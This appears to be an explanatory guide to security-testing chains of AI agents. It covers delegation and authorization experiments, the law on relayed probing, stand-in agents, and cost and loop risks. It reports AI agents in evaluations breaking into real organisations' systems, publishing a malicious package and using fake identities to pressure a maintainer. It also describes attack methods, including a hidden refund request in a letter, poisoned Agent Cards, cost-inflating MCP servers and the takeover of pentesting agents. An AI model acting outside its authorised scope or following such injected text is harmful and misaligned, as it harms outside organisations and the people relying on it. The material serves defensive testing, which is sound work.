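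With token exchange, C cannot use the nested list of earlier agents to detect an inserted hop, because the standard does not allow that list to be used for access decisions. The authorization server has to detect the hop, for example by checking a `may_act` field that names who may act for the customer. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unreviewed write-up, argues that without such a check, a validly signed token can record a delegation that never took place.

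A tester should try replaying the whole request, and also try reusing its grant in a new, freshly signed request, which a check for repeated requests would miss. Some grants allow repeated use, so the tester first needs to know whether the grant is meant to be reusable.

Revocation also needs its own test, because a grant can be cancelled long before it expires. Some designs can also restrict an agent's authority without revoking it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the maximum authority delegated to an agent from the part it may currently use. After a security alert about A, for example, C could temporarily refuse A's requests even though A's credentials were still valid.

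### An experiment with four agents

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, ran tests like these on a system they built at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology to process invented claims for medical costs. A Reimbursement Client starts a claim, which passes through a Patient Agent and a Hospital Agent to an Insurance Agent, which decides it. The Patient Agent creates the authorization, which states the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action.

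The researchers compared four configurations, each of which adds a layer to the one before:

| Configuration | What it adds | What it helps to establish | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Ordinary A2A workflow | Nothing extra | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed description of the current caller | Who is calling | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization, its path and its expiry time | Whose authority the request carries | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
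| C3 | The sender's signature on each request | Who sent this exact request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The times exclude network delay, but about 5 milliseconds is short compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The added delay is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to such checks.

Donno and colleagues then tried 15 attack conditions, and the system rejected 14:

| Attack | Conditions | Result | Deciding layer |
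|---|---|---|---|
| False sender, or a change to the request text, caller description or authorization evidence | 4 | Rejected | C3 |
| Changed amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action | 5 | Rejected | C2 |
| Inserted hop | 1 | Rejected | C2 |
| Changed recipient | 1 | Rejected | C2 |
| Replayed request | 1 | Rejected | C3 |
| Replayed authorization evidence | 1 | Rejected | C2 |
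| Expired evidence | 1 | Rejected | C2 |
| Widened authority | 1 | Accepted | C2 |

The researchers repeated five of the attacks 100 times each. The system rejected all 500 attempts and accepted all 400 legitimate requests. Since the checks are ordinary code, these repetitions show that the code is consistent, but they don't measure what share of other attacks it would catch.

#### Why a valid path did not mean valid authority

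In the accepted case, the researchers added permission to approve reimbursements to the authority that the Patient Agent passed to the Hospital Agent. The path check tested whether the expected agents appeared in the expected order and whether the path ended at the Insurance Agent. The path still met these conditions, and the check did not compare the permissions at one hop with those at the next.

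The bank could make the same mistake. A record of the path from A to B to C might list the right three names but permit A to open a dispute and B to approve refunds. To detect this, the software would have to compare A's permissions with B's.

This tested only the path check and was not a successful attack on the whole system. An outsider who made the same change would also need the secret key that protects the evidence.

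#### An insider with the shared key

In a separate experiment, a dishonest Hospital Agent received that key. It raised the original authorization's limit from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recalculated the protective code on the evidence and signed a new request with its own legitimate key. The request passed every check, including those of the insurance application.

This was possible because the design protected the evidence with an HMAC, a code created and verified with the same secret key. Any agent that could check the evidence could therefore also forge it. A valid code proved that someone with the key had produced the evidence, but it didn't prove that the limit was still the one the Patient Agent had set.

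Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain. The Hospital Agent could then verify the limit with a public key but could not sign a new limit. They also mention macaroons, which are credentials that let a holder add restrictions.

The insider case is not one of the 15 conditions, so the figure of 14 out of 15 leaves out the most serious result. The insider case matters to the bank because B is in the same position as the Hospital Agent. An insider could presumably have widened the permissions too, since it could produce valid evidence and the path check would not have compared the permissions. The researchers do not report that combination.

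#### What the fixed workflow left out

All participants knew the four-agent path in advance, so they could detect an inserted hop just by comparing names with a list. In the bank's chain, B might choose a fraud firm for each dispute, so C would need a rule for deciding which new paths are legitimate. The experiment did not test such a rule.

The replay tests also used only one running copy of each agent. Each copy kept its list of used requests in memory, so the list was lost when the agent restarted. A bank would probably run several copies, and an attacker could send the same request to two of them at once, or resend a request after a restart. The experiment did not test these cases, or the revocation and replacement of keys.

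### DelegationBench and the check on intent

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, describes a system in which agents cannot issue grants themselves. They have to ask a central service, which signs a new grant only if its permissions are a subset of the old ones. Code in this service enforces six properties:

- Authority never grows.
- Policies from the start of the chain continue to apply.
- Every action can be traced back to the original user.
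- After a violation, the service revokes all later grants in the chain.
- Agents make only the API calls on a permitted list.
- Agents return only permitted types of output.

The seventh property is that each subtask still serves the user's original purpose. The check relies partly on a small language model to judge whether a subtask's description contradicts the original goal. Keyword rules can reject a subtask before the model sees it or override the model when it finds a contradiction.

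Patil tested the system on DelegationBench v4, a set of 516 scenarios. Seven attack categories contain 150 of them, and three categories of harmless requests contain the other 366. The abstract, however, refers to all ten as attack categories.

The full system detected all 150 attacks with no false alarms. The list of permitted calls caught 130 of them, and the check on output types caught the other 20. The intent check caught no additional attacks, although it could stop some earlier. With a standard model, the intent check caught only 20 attacks by itself.

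Patil reports 88.3% for the intent check after further training, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage. The figure matches the result of a separate test on the 190 training examples and seems to have been copied from there. When Patil disguised malicious subtasks with careful paraphrases, the intent check caught 3 of 23.

The perfect overall score is little evidence of how the defence would handle unfamiliar attacks, because Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges constructing the attack categories so that one of the checks could catch them. The benchmark is also weaker evidence about attenuation than its name suggests, since it assigns none of its attack categories to the rule that authority never grows. A formal model in TLA+ provides better evidence for that rule. A program explored about 2.7 million states of the model and found no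 violation. This supports the design, but an error in the code could still break the rule.

### "Bounded Agents" and longer chains

Muruaga's system puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway allows an action only if it passes six checks:

1. The acting agent has a verified place in the chain.
2. The action is within its authority and budget, and does not complete a forbidden combination.
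3. The request belongs to the current task.
4. An action with serious effects has a matching approval.
5. The system can record the action.
6. The action fits a description of the task fixed before work began.

Muruaga ran 99 scenarios on chains of two to eight hops, including attempts to widen authority, exhaust a budget or use an expired grant. The gateway correctly allowed 23 and refused the other 76. As with DelegationBench, one person wrote both the program and the scenarios, so the result is more like a passed software test than an independent attack. Muruaga also proves that the potential damage cannot grow from one hop to the next if the gateway tracks authority and budgets correctly. But it may stay the same, so a longer chain is not necessarily safer.

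The gateway tracks combinations only within one session, so an agent could read confidential data in one session and send it out in another. Muruaga tried this, and the gateway allowed it.

No language model takes part in the gateway's decisions, but people have to write good rules for it. The next table compares the three systems:

| System | Enforced by code | Specified by people | Judged by a model |
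|---|---|---|---|
| Donno and colleagues | Signatures, unchanged authorization details, path, expiry and replay | The four agents and their keys | Nothing |
| Patil | Narrowing of authority, permitted calls and output types, revocation | Lists of calls, output types and suspicious words | Whether a subtask contradicts the original goal |
| Muruaga | Authority, budgets, forbidden combinations and approvals | Classes of action, forbidden combinations and the task description | Nothing |

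Errors in the human specifications can allow attacks to succeed. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions from the rules, the success rate of data theft in one benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%.

Patil's and Muruaga's systems also rely on a trusted service that sees the requests. The bank, the processor and the fraud firm would have to share such a service or connect several. Neither study tests a chain in which each company runs its own service.

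### Harm within valid authority

Even perfect attenuation would not stop an agent from misusing a permission it legitimately holds. Suppose the bank authorizes A to request refunds of up to EUR 120, and B to approve them. A stranger's letter could then lead A to request a refund of EUR 100. That refund would be wrong even though A is the real sender, the authority comes from the bank, and the amount is within the limit.

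Muruaga's results on InjecAgent provide the best evidence for this objection. The benchmark has 1,054 cases in which injected text calls for a harmful tool call. Muruaga assumed that the model had obeyed the text, rather than running a live model, and tested whether the gateway would block the call. The 544 data-theft cases need more than one action, such as reading a record and sending it out, and the gateway blocked them all. Of the 510 direct-harm attacks, 60.4% succeeded. These attacks needed only one action, which was within the agent's authority.

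In another test using the AgentDojo benchmark, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's work. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 14 of those, the attack used the same kind of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. The gateway could not distinguish the wanted action from the unwanted one because its rules covered only the kind of action, not its details.

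Patil concedes the same weakness. An agent allowed to query records to decide who qualifies for a benefit can also use that query to profile people by ethnic group. The check on output types catches this only if the result has a forbidden label. Patil also gives eight subtask descriptions that could be either harmless or malicious, including a request to review applicants' records for possible ineligibility. None of the intent checks could distinguish the two meanings.

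Attenuation is still useful despite the objection. It limits a false refund to EUR 120 instead of EUR 9,000, and Muruaga's forbidden combinations stopped every data theft in the InjecAgent test. But a tester who finds that authority never grows should also report the worst action each agent can still take within its authority, and try that action on an invented case.

The bank could then tighten the rules for those actions. For example, B could allow refunds only to the card that made the payment. But stricter rules also block legitimate work. The agent completed 68.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without Muruaga's gateway. With the gateway, it completed 58.8% when a simulated person could approve serious actions and 50.0% when nobody could.

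## Whose permission a multi-hop test needs

A test of delegated authority sends agent B requests it should refuse. To run one, the bank needs the payment processor's permission, and the fraud firm's too if the test could reach agent C.

### How discovery outgrows the test scope

The bank's test scope, meaning the systems and actions the test may touch, might list agent A, the mail server and 20 invented customers, allow messages to addresses the tester controls, and rule out refunds. (It has nothing to do with the scopes in an OAuth token.)

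In a website test, the tester chooses where each request goes and can check the address against the list first, but with a connected agent, A's model chooses. If the tester asks A which company checks payments for fraud, A may send the question to B, and B may send it to C. Three companies' computers have then processed the question, although only the bank agreed to a test.

A list of systems is therefore not enough. The test scope also needs to state which systems A may contact during the test.

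### The argument for probing B through A

A tester might reason as follows:

1. The bank may test A, and it has hired the tester to do so.
2. The processor allows A to send requests to B.
3. Anything that A sends to B is a request from A, even if the tester wrote it.
4. The tester may therefore probe B through A.

The first premise is correct, and the third accurately describes B's login check. The second is true only of some requests. The processor agreed to receive disputes from the bank's customers, but that agreement covers ordinary use and does not permit testing. A question about B's tools is not a dispute. An invented dispute looks like a real one, but the processor would open a case for a customer who does not exist and might pay the fraud firm to check the payment.

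The bank also cannot give the tester a permission it does not have, so if its contract does not let it attack B, hiring a tester does not make the attack permitted. A tester who attacked B through A would in effect be using A as a confused deputy.

The argument would work if the processor had also agreed to tests of B through A. The bank can ask for that agreement or write it into the contract.

Some questions are harder to classify as ordinary use or testing. A real customer might reasonably ask who will see her payment data, and A might then ask B. A tester who asks the same question once is doing only what the processor expected. Thirty systematic questions about B's tools are clearly a test, but there is no obvious point at which ordinary use ends.

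### Public cards, open servers and what attackers can see

Anyone may read a public Agent Card, and publishing one invites contact. The card also describes the agent's work and how callers must log in. A stranger who follows those instructions can send B a dispute if the processor accepts the stranger as a partner, but a tester who goes through A reaches B without the processor making that decision.

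Servers without a login are a harder case for requiring permission, because they answer anyone and their owners could have added a login. That fairly justifies asking such a server what it offers, but it is a much weaker justification for calling its tools, because the missing login may be a mistake. One of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues found was an internal customer database, and its owner surely did not mean to let strangers search it.

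Defenders also need to know what attackers can already see. Bishop Fox's *Introducing AIMap*, which presents an open-source scanner for exposed AI systems, argues that attackers have this information and most organisations do not. Building such a scanner now takes an afternoon, so withholding one would not protect anyone for long.

This is a strong argument for the bank to examine its own systems as an attacker would, but a weaker one for testing the processor's. Bishop Fox restricts the tool to authorized testing. The tool's attack functions run only after the operator switches them on and confirms the target, but it cannot check whether that confirmation is truthful.

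The bank still has an interest in C, which handles its customers' data. If the processor refuses a test, the bank may not learn of a serious flaw. The bank can insist on a list of the processor's subcontractors and evidence that someone has tested them, or switch to another processor. A secret test would give it better evidence, but would put companies at risk without their consent.

### Reading, listing, calling and attacking

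The objections are easier to assess if the tester separates four kinds of contact:

| Contact | Example | Effect on the remote system | Permission the tester should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a published document | Fetching B's public Agent Card | The server sends a file meant for anyone | None beyond its publication |
| Listing tools | Sending `tools/list` to the case database | The server describes itself to a client | The owner's, or at least a server that plainly serves the public |
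| Calling a tool or giving a task | Sending B an invented dispute | Software runs and may create a record | The owner's permission to test |
| Attempting an attack | Sending a letter with a hidden request for a refund | The agent may break one of its owner's rules | Written permission from the owner of every system on the path |

Relayed probing blurs these categories because A may turn what looks like a simple request for a list into a tool call or a new task for B. The tester should therefore classify each question by the most serious action A could plausibly take in response.

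### US law after *Van Buren*

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization", as outside hackers typically do. It also prohibits exceeding authorized access, which means using a computer with permission but obtaining information there that one has no right to.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorized access when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to get that record through that computer. The court described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it.

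Suppose the tester's account with the processor is allowed to read the bank's own cases. Reading them out of curiosity would not break the rule in *Van Buren*. Getting B to return another bank's case might break it, because that part of the database is closed to the account. The decision is less helpful if the only barrier is a contract that forbids testing, because the Supreme Court left open in a footnote whether limits in contracts and policies count, or only technical limits.

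The legal position is clearer for an Agent Card that anyone can fetch. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, where the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorization. The same reasoning seems to cover a public card, although the case did not concern agents.

#### The policy on good-faith research

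Federal prosecutors also follow the charging policy in the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. They should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must have the sole purpose of testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and it must be done in a way designed to avoid harm to the public. The results must be used mainly to make the class of systems tested, or its users, safer.

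Under the policy, prosecutors also do not charge someone with access without authorization if a person "with the authority to grant such authorization" had allowed it. The bank has no such authority over B, so its letter of permission would not count as the processor's, though the tester might still qualify as a good-faith researcher.

Prosecutors will not treat a breach of terms of service alone as a crime, which largely answers the question in the *Van Buren* footnote for their own cases. But if the processor sends the tester a clear written order to stop, they will regard any later access as unauthorized. When the Department of Justice announced the policy in 2022, it also stressed that calling the work research does not protect someone who looks for flaws in order to extort a company.

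The policy gives a tester limited protection because it is guidance for federal prosecutors and creates no right a defendant can enforce in court. The CFAA also allows civil claims, so the processor could sue over a test that no prosecutor would charge.

### Who accesses a remote agent

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on August 4, 2026, an appeals court considered who "accesses" a website when a user acts through an AI agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed on Amazon.

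In March, a district court barred the assistant from Amazon. According to the JOLT Digest, the court distinguished sharply between the user's consent and Amazon's authorization. The reply to the argument about A and B is similar, since permission from one party does not count as permission from the other.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on a different ground. The court considered the assistant a tool, not a person, and held that the user accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had not accessed them under the CFAA (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

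A tester should be careful about relying on this decision. It concerned a preliminary injunction, and the court expressly limited it to the CFAA and the facts before it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. The court therefore did not reject the district court's distinction between two kinds of consent.

The technical arrangement also differed from the bank's. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only advised the assistant on what to do next. In relayed probing, A runs on the bank's servers and contacts the processor's servers directly, while the tester's computer never contacts them. If A is only a tool, a court would have to decide whether the bank or the tester accessed B, which *Amazon v. Perplexity* does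 not resolve.

California's computer crime law could make the tester's position worse. According to McCarthy, the court read the law as focusing on the person "accessing or causing the access". A tester who gets A to question B arguably causes access. The tester may also face contract claims. In comments on the same article, Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court confirmed that Amazon could still regulate its users through terms of service.

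### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits relayed probing more closely. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data held in any computer, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The two computers can be different, as when a tester causes the bank's computer to act in order to use a program on the processor's.

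The intent does not have to concern a particular computer, so a tester could be liable for reaching C without having known its name. But the tester must know that the access is unauthorized, and someone who honestly believed that A answered every question itself would not know this. Once the tester has learned from a reply that B belongs to another company, it would be harder to claim ignorance when sending the next question.

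Under section 17, access is unauthorized unless the person gaining it is entitled to control that kind of access or has consent from someone who is. The processor can consent for B, but the bank ordinarily cannot. The consent must also cover access "of the kind in question", so consent to submit disputes may not extend to looking for flaws.

Section 3 covers unauthorized acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it. A tester who flooded B with questions could fall under it. The Act has no defence for good-faith security research, and the American charging policy does not bind British prosecutors. A tester working in both countries should therefore plan for the stricter rules.

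### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its systems in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that developers' policies often discouraged it.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced standard terms for AI research. They cover tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass its safety measures. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes them alongside an older set of terms for conventional systems such as websites and programming interfaces. An organisation can adopt either set or both, but it cannot retroactively withdraw the protection from research that met the terms.

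The older terms apply to new programmes by default, but an organisation has to opt in to the AI terms. If it hasn't, a tester might have less protection when attempting prompt injection than when looking for an ordinary software flaw, so testers need to check which terms each organisation has adopted.

Adopting a safe harbour also does not change which systems are in scope. If the bank adopts both sets of terms, they bind only the bank. For a test of the whole chain, the processor would have to make its own promise and list B as in scope, and the fraud firm would have to do the same for C. The promises would also need to be compatible. For example, if the processor allowed only tests from registered accounts, a question relayed through A might fall outside its terms.

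### Two evaluations that reached outside organisations

Written permission does not stop an agent from going beyond it. In 2026, two organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI agents reported cases where this happened. Neither case involved a chain like the bank's, but in both, the agents chose their own targets.

#### Anthropic's review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was working in a fictional scenario that required it to break into a machine on the network and find a hidden piece of information.

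According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In one scenario, the fictional company shared its name with a real web domain. In four runs, a model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran.

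Anthropic had described a boundary that did not exist in the network and had set no limits on where the models could look. It thinks clearly stating what was in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. That may be right for a model that believes it is in a simulation, but the evidence is mixed. In the four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but none of the runs stopped for that reason. A newer research model did stop when it realised its target was real, but only after it had broken in.

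Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, so a tester cannot assume that a test stayed in scope just because nobody complained.

#### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately opened its connection to the internet so that agents could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

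The agents used a connection that AISI had given them and did not break out of their isolated machines. No instruction specifically forbade them to direct the connection at other people, and AISI had disabled the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits, but agents took similar actions in runs with correct instructions.

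Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. That rate, about 21%, would be a poor estimate of the model's general behaviour because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI is now adding finer controls on network access and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Its existing monitoring caught the unusual traffic, but staff discovered it on July 28, three days after agents began acting outside the intended limits. Live monitoring might have shortened that period. A list of permitted addresses could have prevented many of the contacts if it excluded public sites where agents could write to strangers.

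A block on a connection can fail. Anthropic recalls that OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. The bank therefore needs both a technical limit and someone to monitor whether it works.

### Rules for an ownership boundary

The bank and its tester can turn these lessons into a procedure:

1. Before the test, the bank writes down which systems are in scope, which actions the tester may take, and which remote agents A may contact. It blocks all other connections and checks that the block works.
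2. When the tester finds another company's agent, the tester stops before sending it a question or a task. An unfamiliar domain or a different provider on an Agent Card is reason enough to stop. If the owner is unclear, the tester treats the agent as someone else's.
3. The tester records the agent in the graph as not examined.
4. The bank asks the agent's owner for consent, or the tester replaces the agent with a stand-in.
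5. The tester continues within the new limits and stops again at the next boundary.

Consent should specify the systems, kinds of test, dates, maximum number of requests and a person who can stop the test. If the processor consents to an attack on B, it should also state what B may send to C, because its consent does not cover the fraud firm.

If a relayed question reaches B before anyone knows that B exists, the tester cannot undo the contact but can stop, keep the reply as evidence and tell the bank, so that the bank can inform the processor.

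#### Stand-ins for remote agents

A stand-in is a program that takes the place of a remote agent during a test. The bank sets up a copy of A and replaces B's address in the copy's settings with the stand-in's. It also removes A's live credentials for B from the copy and blocks B's real address, so that a mistake in the settings cannot send test traffic to the processor. If A checks signed Agent Cards, the test copy has to accept a key made for the stand-in.

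The choice of stand-in depends on what the bank wants to find out:

| Stand-in for B | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Program that records messages | Exactly what A sends | How A handles a reply |
| Program with prepared replies | How A reacts to a refusal, a request for more data or a malicious answer | How B would reply |
| Language model given B's public card | Whether some agent might obey the message that A wrote | Whether B would obey it |
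| Test copy of B from the processor | How B's model and rules treat the message | Any difference between the copy and the live agent |

For the first three, the bank already has everything it needs from the processor. The fourth gives much better evidence about B, but the processor has to build it, using invented cases and replacing or blocking the connection to C.

To test the stranger's letter, the bank could start with the program that records messages. If A forwarded the refund request, the bank would send the recorded message to the processor and ask to test it on a copy of B. The processor could put another recording program in C's place. If the copy of B then sent that program something suspicious, the processor would have evidence to take to the fraud firm.

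In this sequence, a company receives test traffic only if it has agreed to it. This approach is slower than typing a question into A's chat window, and it depends on whether the processor is willing to help. If the processor refuses, the bank can still fix what A forwards, and B stays in the graph marked as unexamined.

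## Damage that profiling can cause

A test can do damage even when every owner in the chain has agreed to it. A question to agent A may change a customer's record, a reply may carry an attack on the tester's software, and someone who steals the finished profile could use it to plan an attack. Safeguards exist for each of these risks, but most also hide something the tester wants to find.

### Questions that turn into actions

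Sending `tools/list` to the mail server should not run any of its tools, because the server only returns descriptions. Asking A a question is riskier, because A's model can call tools while it prepares an answer. If the tester asks whether A can write to customers, A may send a message to find out.

Telling A to describe its tools without using them helps, but A may not comply. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites findings that vague instructions lead agents to make unwarranted assumptions and take risky actions, and that agents often go ahead with an action even after naming its risk.

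In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers probed six agents over two weeks. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email. The agent had no tool for this, so it looked for alternatives and, with the researcher's approval, reset its entire email setup. It lost access to its mail and reported that the email was gone, although a copy remained on the provider's server.

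The study looked for possible failures and did not measure how often they happen. A bank would also give A much less freedom. Still, a tester should be careful about asking an agent to do something it has no tool for, since it may improvise.

Agents also repeat calls that change data. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports an earlier finding that agents did this in 56–74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. If B is slow to confirm an invented dispute, A may open a second one.

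The tester has to check more than A's answer to notice such effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that many evaluations count a completed request as a success even if the agent also made extra changes. Its benchmark compares every write with an explicit list of permitted ones. The bank's tester can similarly list the permitted writes before each question and check the logs against that list afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends recording an agent's tool calls and comparing them with the model's output.

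#### What a read-only label is worth

An MCP server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world. A client should assume that an unlabeled tool is destructive, unsafe to repeat and connected to the outside world. But many servers omit the labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations.

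The post also warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. An honest supplier's label can also mislead. The supplier might call a fraud check read-only because it changes no records, even though the bank pays a fee for each check.

Only restrictions on the tool, such as a sandbox or network controls, can give a firm guarantee. For example, the processor could give its case database tool a read-only credential. A mislabelled tool would then be unable to change a case, but the tester could not find out what it does with its normal permissions.

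#### Safeguards against unwanted changes

| Safeguard | How it limits the damage | What the tester may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test account with invented customers | Changes should affect only invented records | Rules and tools that apply only to real accounts |
| Simulated tools | No real tool runs | Effects that the tool's description leaves out |
| Approval before state-changing calls | A person can stop the call | Everything A would have done after a refused call |

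*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes ToolEmu, which replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them. The bank could first use simulated tools to see which calls A attempts, then run the important ones in a test account. Approval is most useful for the remaining calls that could affect someone outside the test, such as those that send mail.

The bank can apply these safeguards only to tools it controls. Approving a message from A to B does not let the bank approve each call B then makes, so the processor needs its own safeguards.

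### Loops, costs and overload

When agents delegate work, one request becomes many, and a loop can keep the requests going after the tester has left. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In another test, a researcher sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, which overloaded the mail server.

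Most agent software limits how long one agent can work on a task. The three programs compared in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) stop after 25 to 40 steps. But a separate limit for each agent does little to limit a chain of agents. If agents A, B and C may each make ten calls per task, then in the worst case one question leads A to send B ten tasks, B to send C 100, and C to make 1,000 tool calls.

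A program can also look for repeated calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that fingerprints each call by its tool name and arguments, then compares the fingerprint with those of the last 20 calls. It catches an identical loop within three repetitions. It would probably have missed the nine-day conversation, because the agents kept writing new messages.

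Failed tool calls can make profiling more expensive. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that failed calls in its tests caused the software to send the whole history to the model again, so the input grew rapidly. A tester who sends faulty calls to learn from the error messages may therefore pay more than expected.

A hostile server can exploit the same weakness. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text that a malicious MCP server showed to the agent. The agent still completed its task, but it made many unnecessary calls that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. A tester who checked only the final answer would not notice the extra cost until the bill arrived.

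#### Setting a budget that works

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects. One user reported an unintended bill of about $2,150. Khan selected projects partly because people had complained about costs, so the cases show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

Khan also compared ways to enforce a spending limit:

- A limit on the number of calls works poorly because calls vary in price. Some tests overshot the spending limit by as much as 1,395% of its value.
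- A check after each call tracks the money spent, but it allows one call too many.
- A check before each call reserves the highest likely cost and refuses the call if too little money is left. Khan's version never exceeded the limit in the live tests.

Agents that share a budget can overspend it if each checks the balance before the others have deducted their costs. When Khan recreated this error, all 30 runs went over the limit. A counter that handled one request at a time prevented overspending in all 30.

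The safer check reduces coverage. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call, so a test may stop with money left. The estimate also fails for models that bill for hidden reasoning, because the caller cannot limit that reasoning in advance. If a budget runs out, the tester should mark the remaining agents as unexamined, since an empty branch in the graph would look like a complete result.

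A spending limit at the bank does not control what B spends on C, so the processor has to set its own limit. The two companies should also agree on a maximum number of requests. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also recommends strict time limits on tools. These limits protect a server from endless jobs, but they can cut off a slow fraud check before it reveals anything.

### When the target attacks the tester

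A program that profiles agents, such as *Agent Interrogator*, usually passes the target's answers to its own language model, and may also pass it Agent Cards and tool descriptions. A hostile supplier can put instructions in any of this text, as in the poisoned-card attacks.

The effect of a hostile instruction can outlast the reply that contained it. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes an agent's next action as depending on the visible tool descriptions and on a memory the agent updates after every result. One hostile answer early in an interrogation could therefore influence all the later questions. The tester's program might record tools that do not exist, stop early or ask the next agent to do something harmful.

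The danger is greater if the testing program can also run commands. *Pwning AI Pentesters*, a set of slides from the 2026 TROOPERS conference, describes a hypothetical company whose AI tester continuously scans its public code and documentation. An attacker would only have to plant text there and wait for the tester to read it. The AI Now Institute warns that agents used to judge whether outside code is safe can expose their users to the risks they are supposed to find.

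#### An examination of 12 testing agents

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents for security testing, including PentestGPT and PentAGI, with each agent's strongest protections turned on. They assumed that the attacker controlled only the system under test and knew nothing about the tester.

These programs generally have three main parts. The *front end* handles contact with the user and plays little part in the attacks. The *orchestrator* runs the model's main loop and normally holds the access keys. The *worker* carries out commands against the target, usually in a sandbox that separates it from the rest of the computer. The attack can go through five stages:

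1. The testing agent finds a file that seems necessary for its work and opens it, which gives the attacker control of the worker.
2. The attacker moves from the worker to the orchestrator.
3. The attacker makes changes that survive a restart.
4. The attacker escapes from the sandbox.
5. The attacker controls the tester's computer.

The file contained no instructions to the model, so a filter for prompt injection would not have helped. In the automated experiment, the first stage succeeded in 176 of 180 runs, or 97.8%. In the other four, the model refused to start a security test. Every model that started the test fell into the trap, even though the agents inspected the file before running it.

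| What the attacker could do | Testing agents affected (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Run code on the worker | 12 |
| Use the worker against any other target | 12 |
| Reach keys or other secrets | 11 |
| Keep control after a restart by changing the program or its settings | 10 |
| Get out of the sandbox in some form, or start without one | 10 |
| Run code on the tester's computer | 8 or 9 |

The last figure is uncertain because the text gives eight and the summary table appears to list nine.

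There are also reasons to be cautious about the 97.8% figure. The experiment tested ten of the agents with six models and three traps, and ran each combination only once. It recreated the agents' instructions and tools in a common program instead of running the original software. The researchers also work for Cracken, which sells a product in this field. But the rate was high across all six models, so one weak model is unlikely to explain the result.

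The second row is especially serious for a test with a strict scope. Seven of the agents had rules meant to restrict their actions, such as a list of forbidden targets. The software checked the model's requests but not what the worker did. An attacker who controlled the worker could ignore the rules and attack a stranger from the tester's address.

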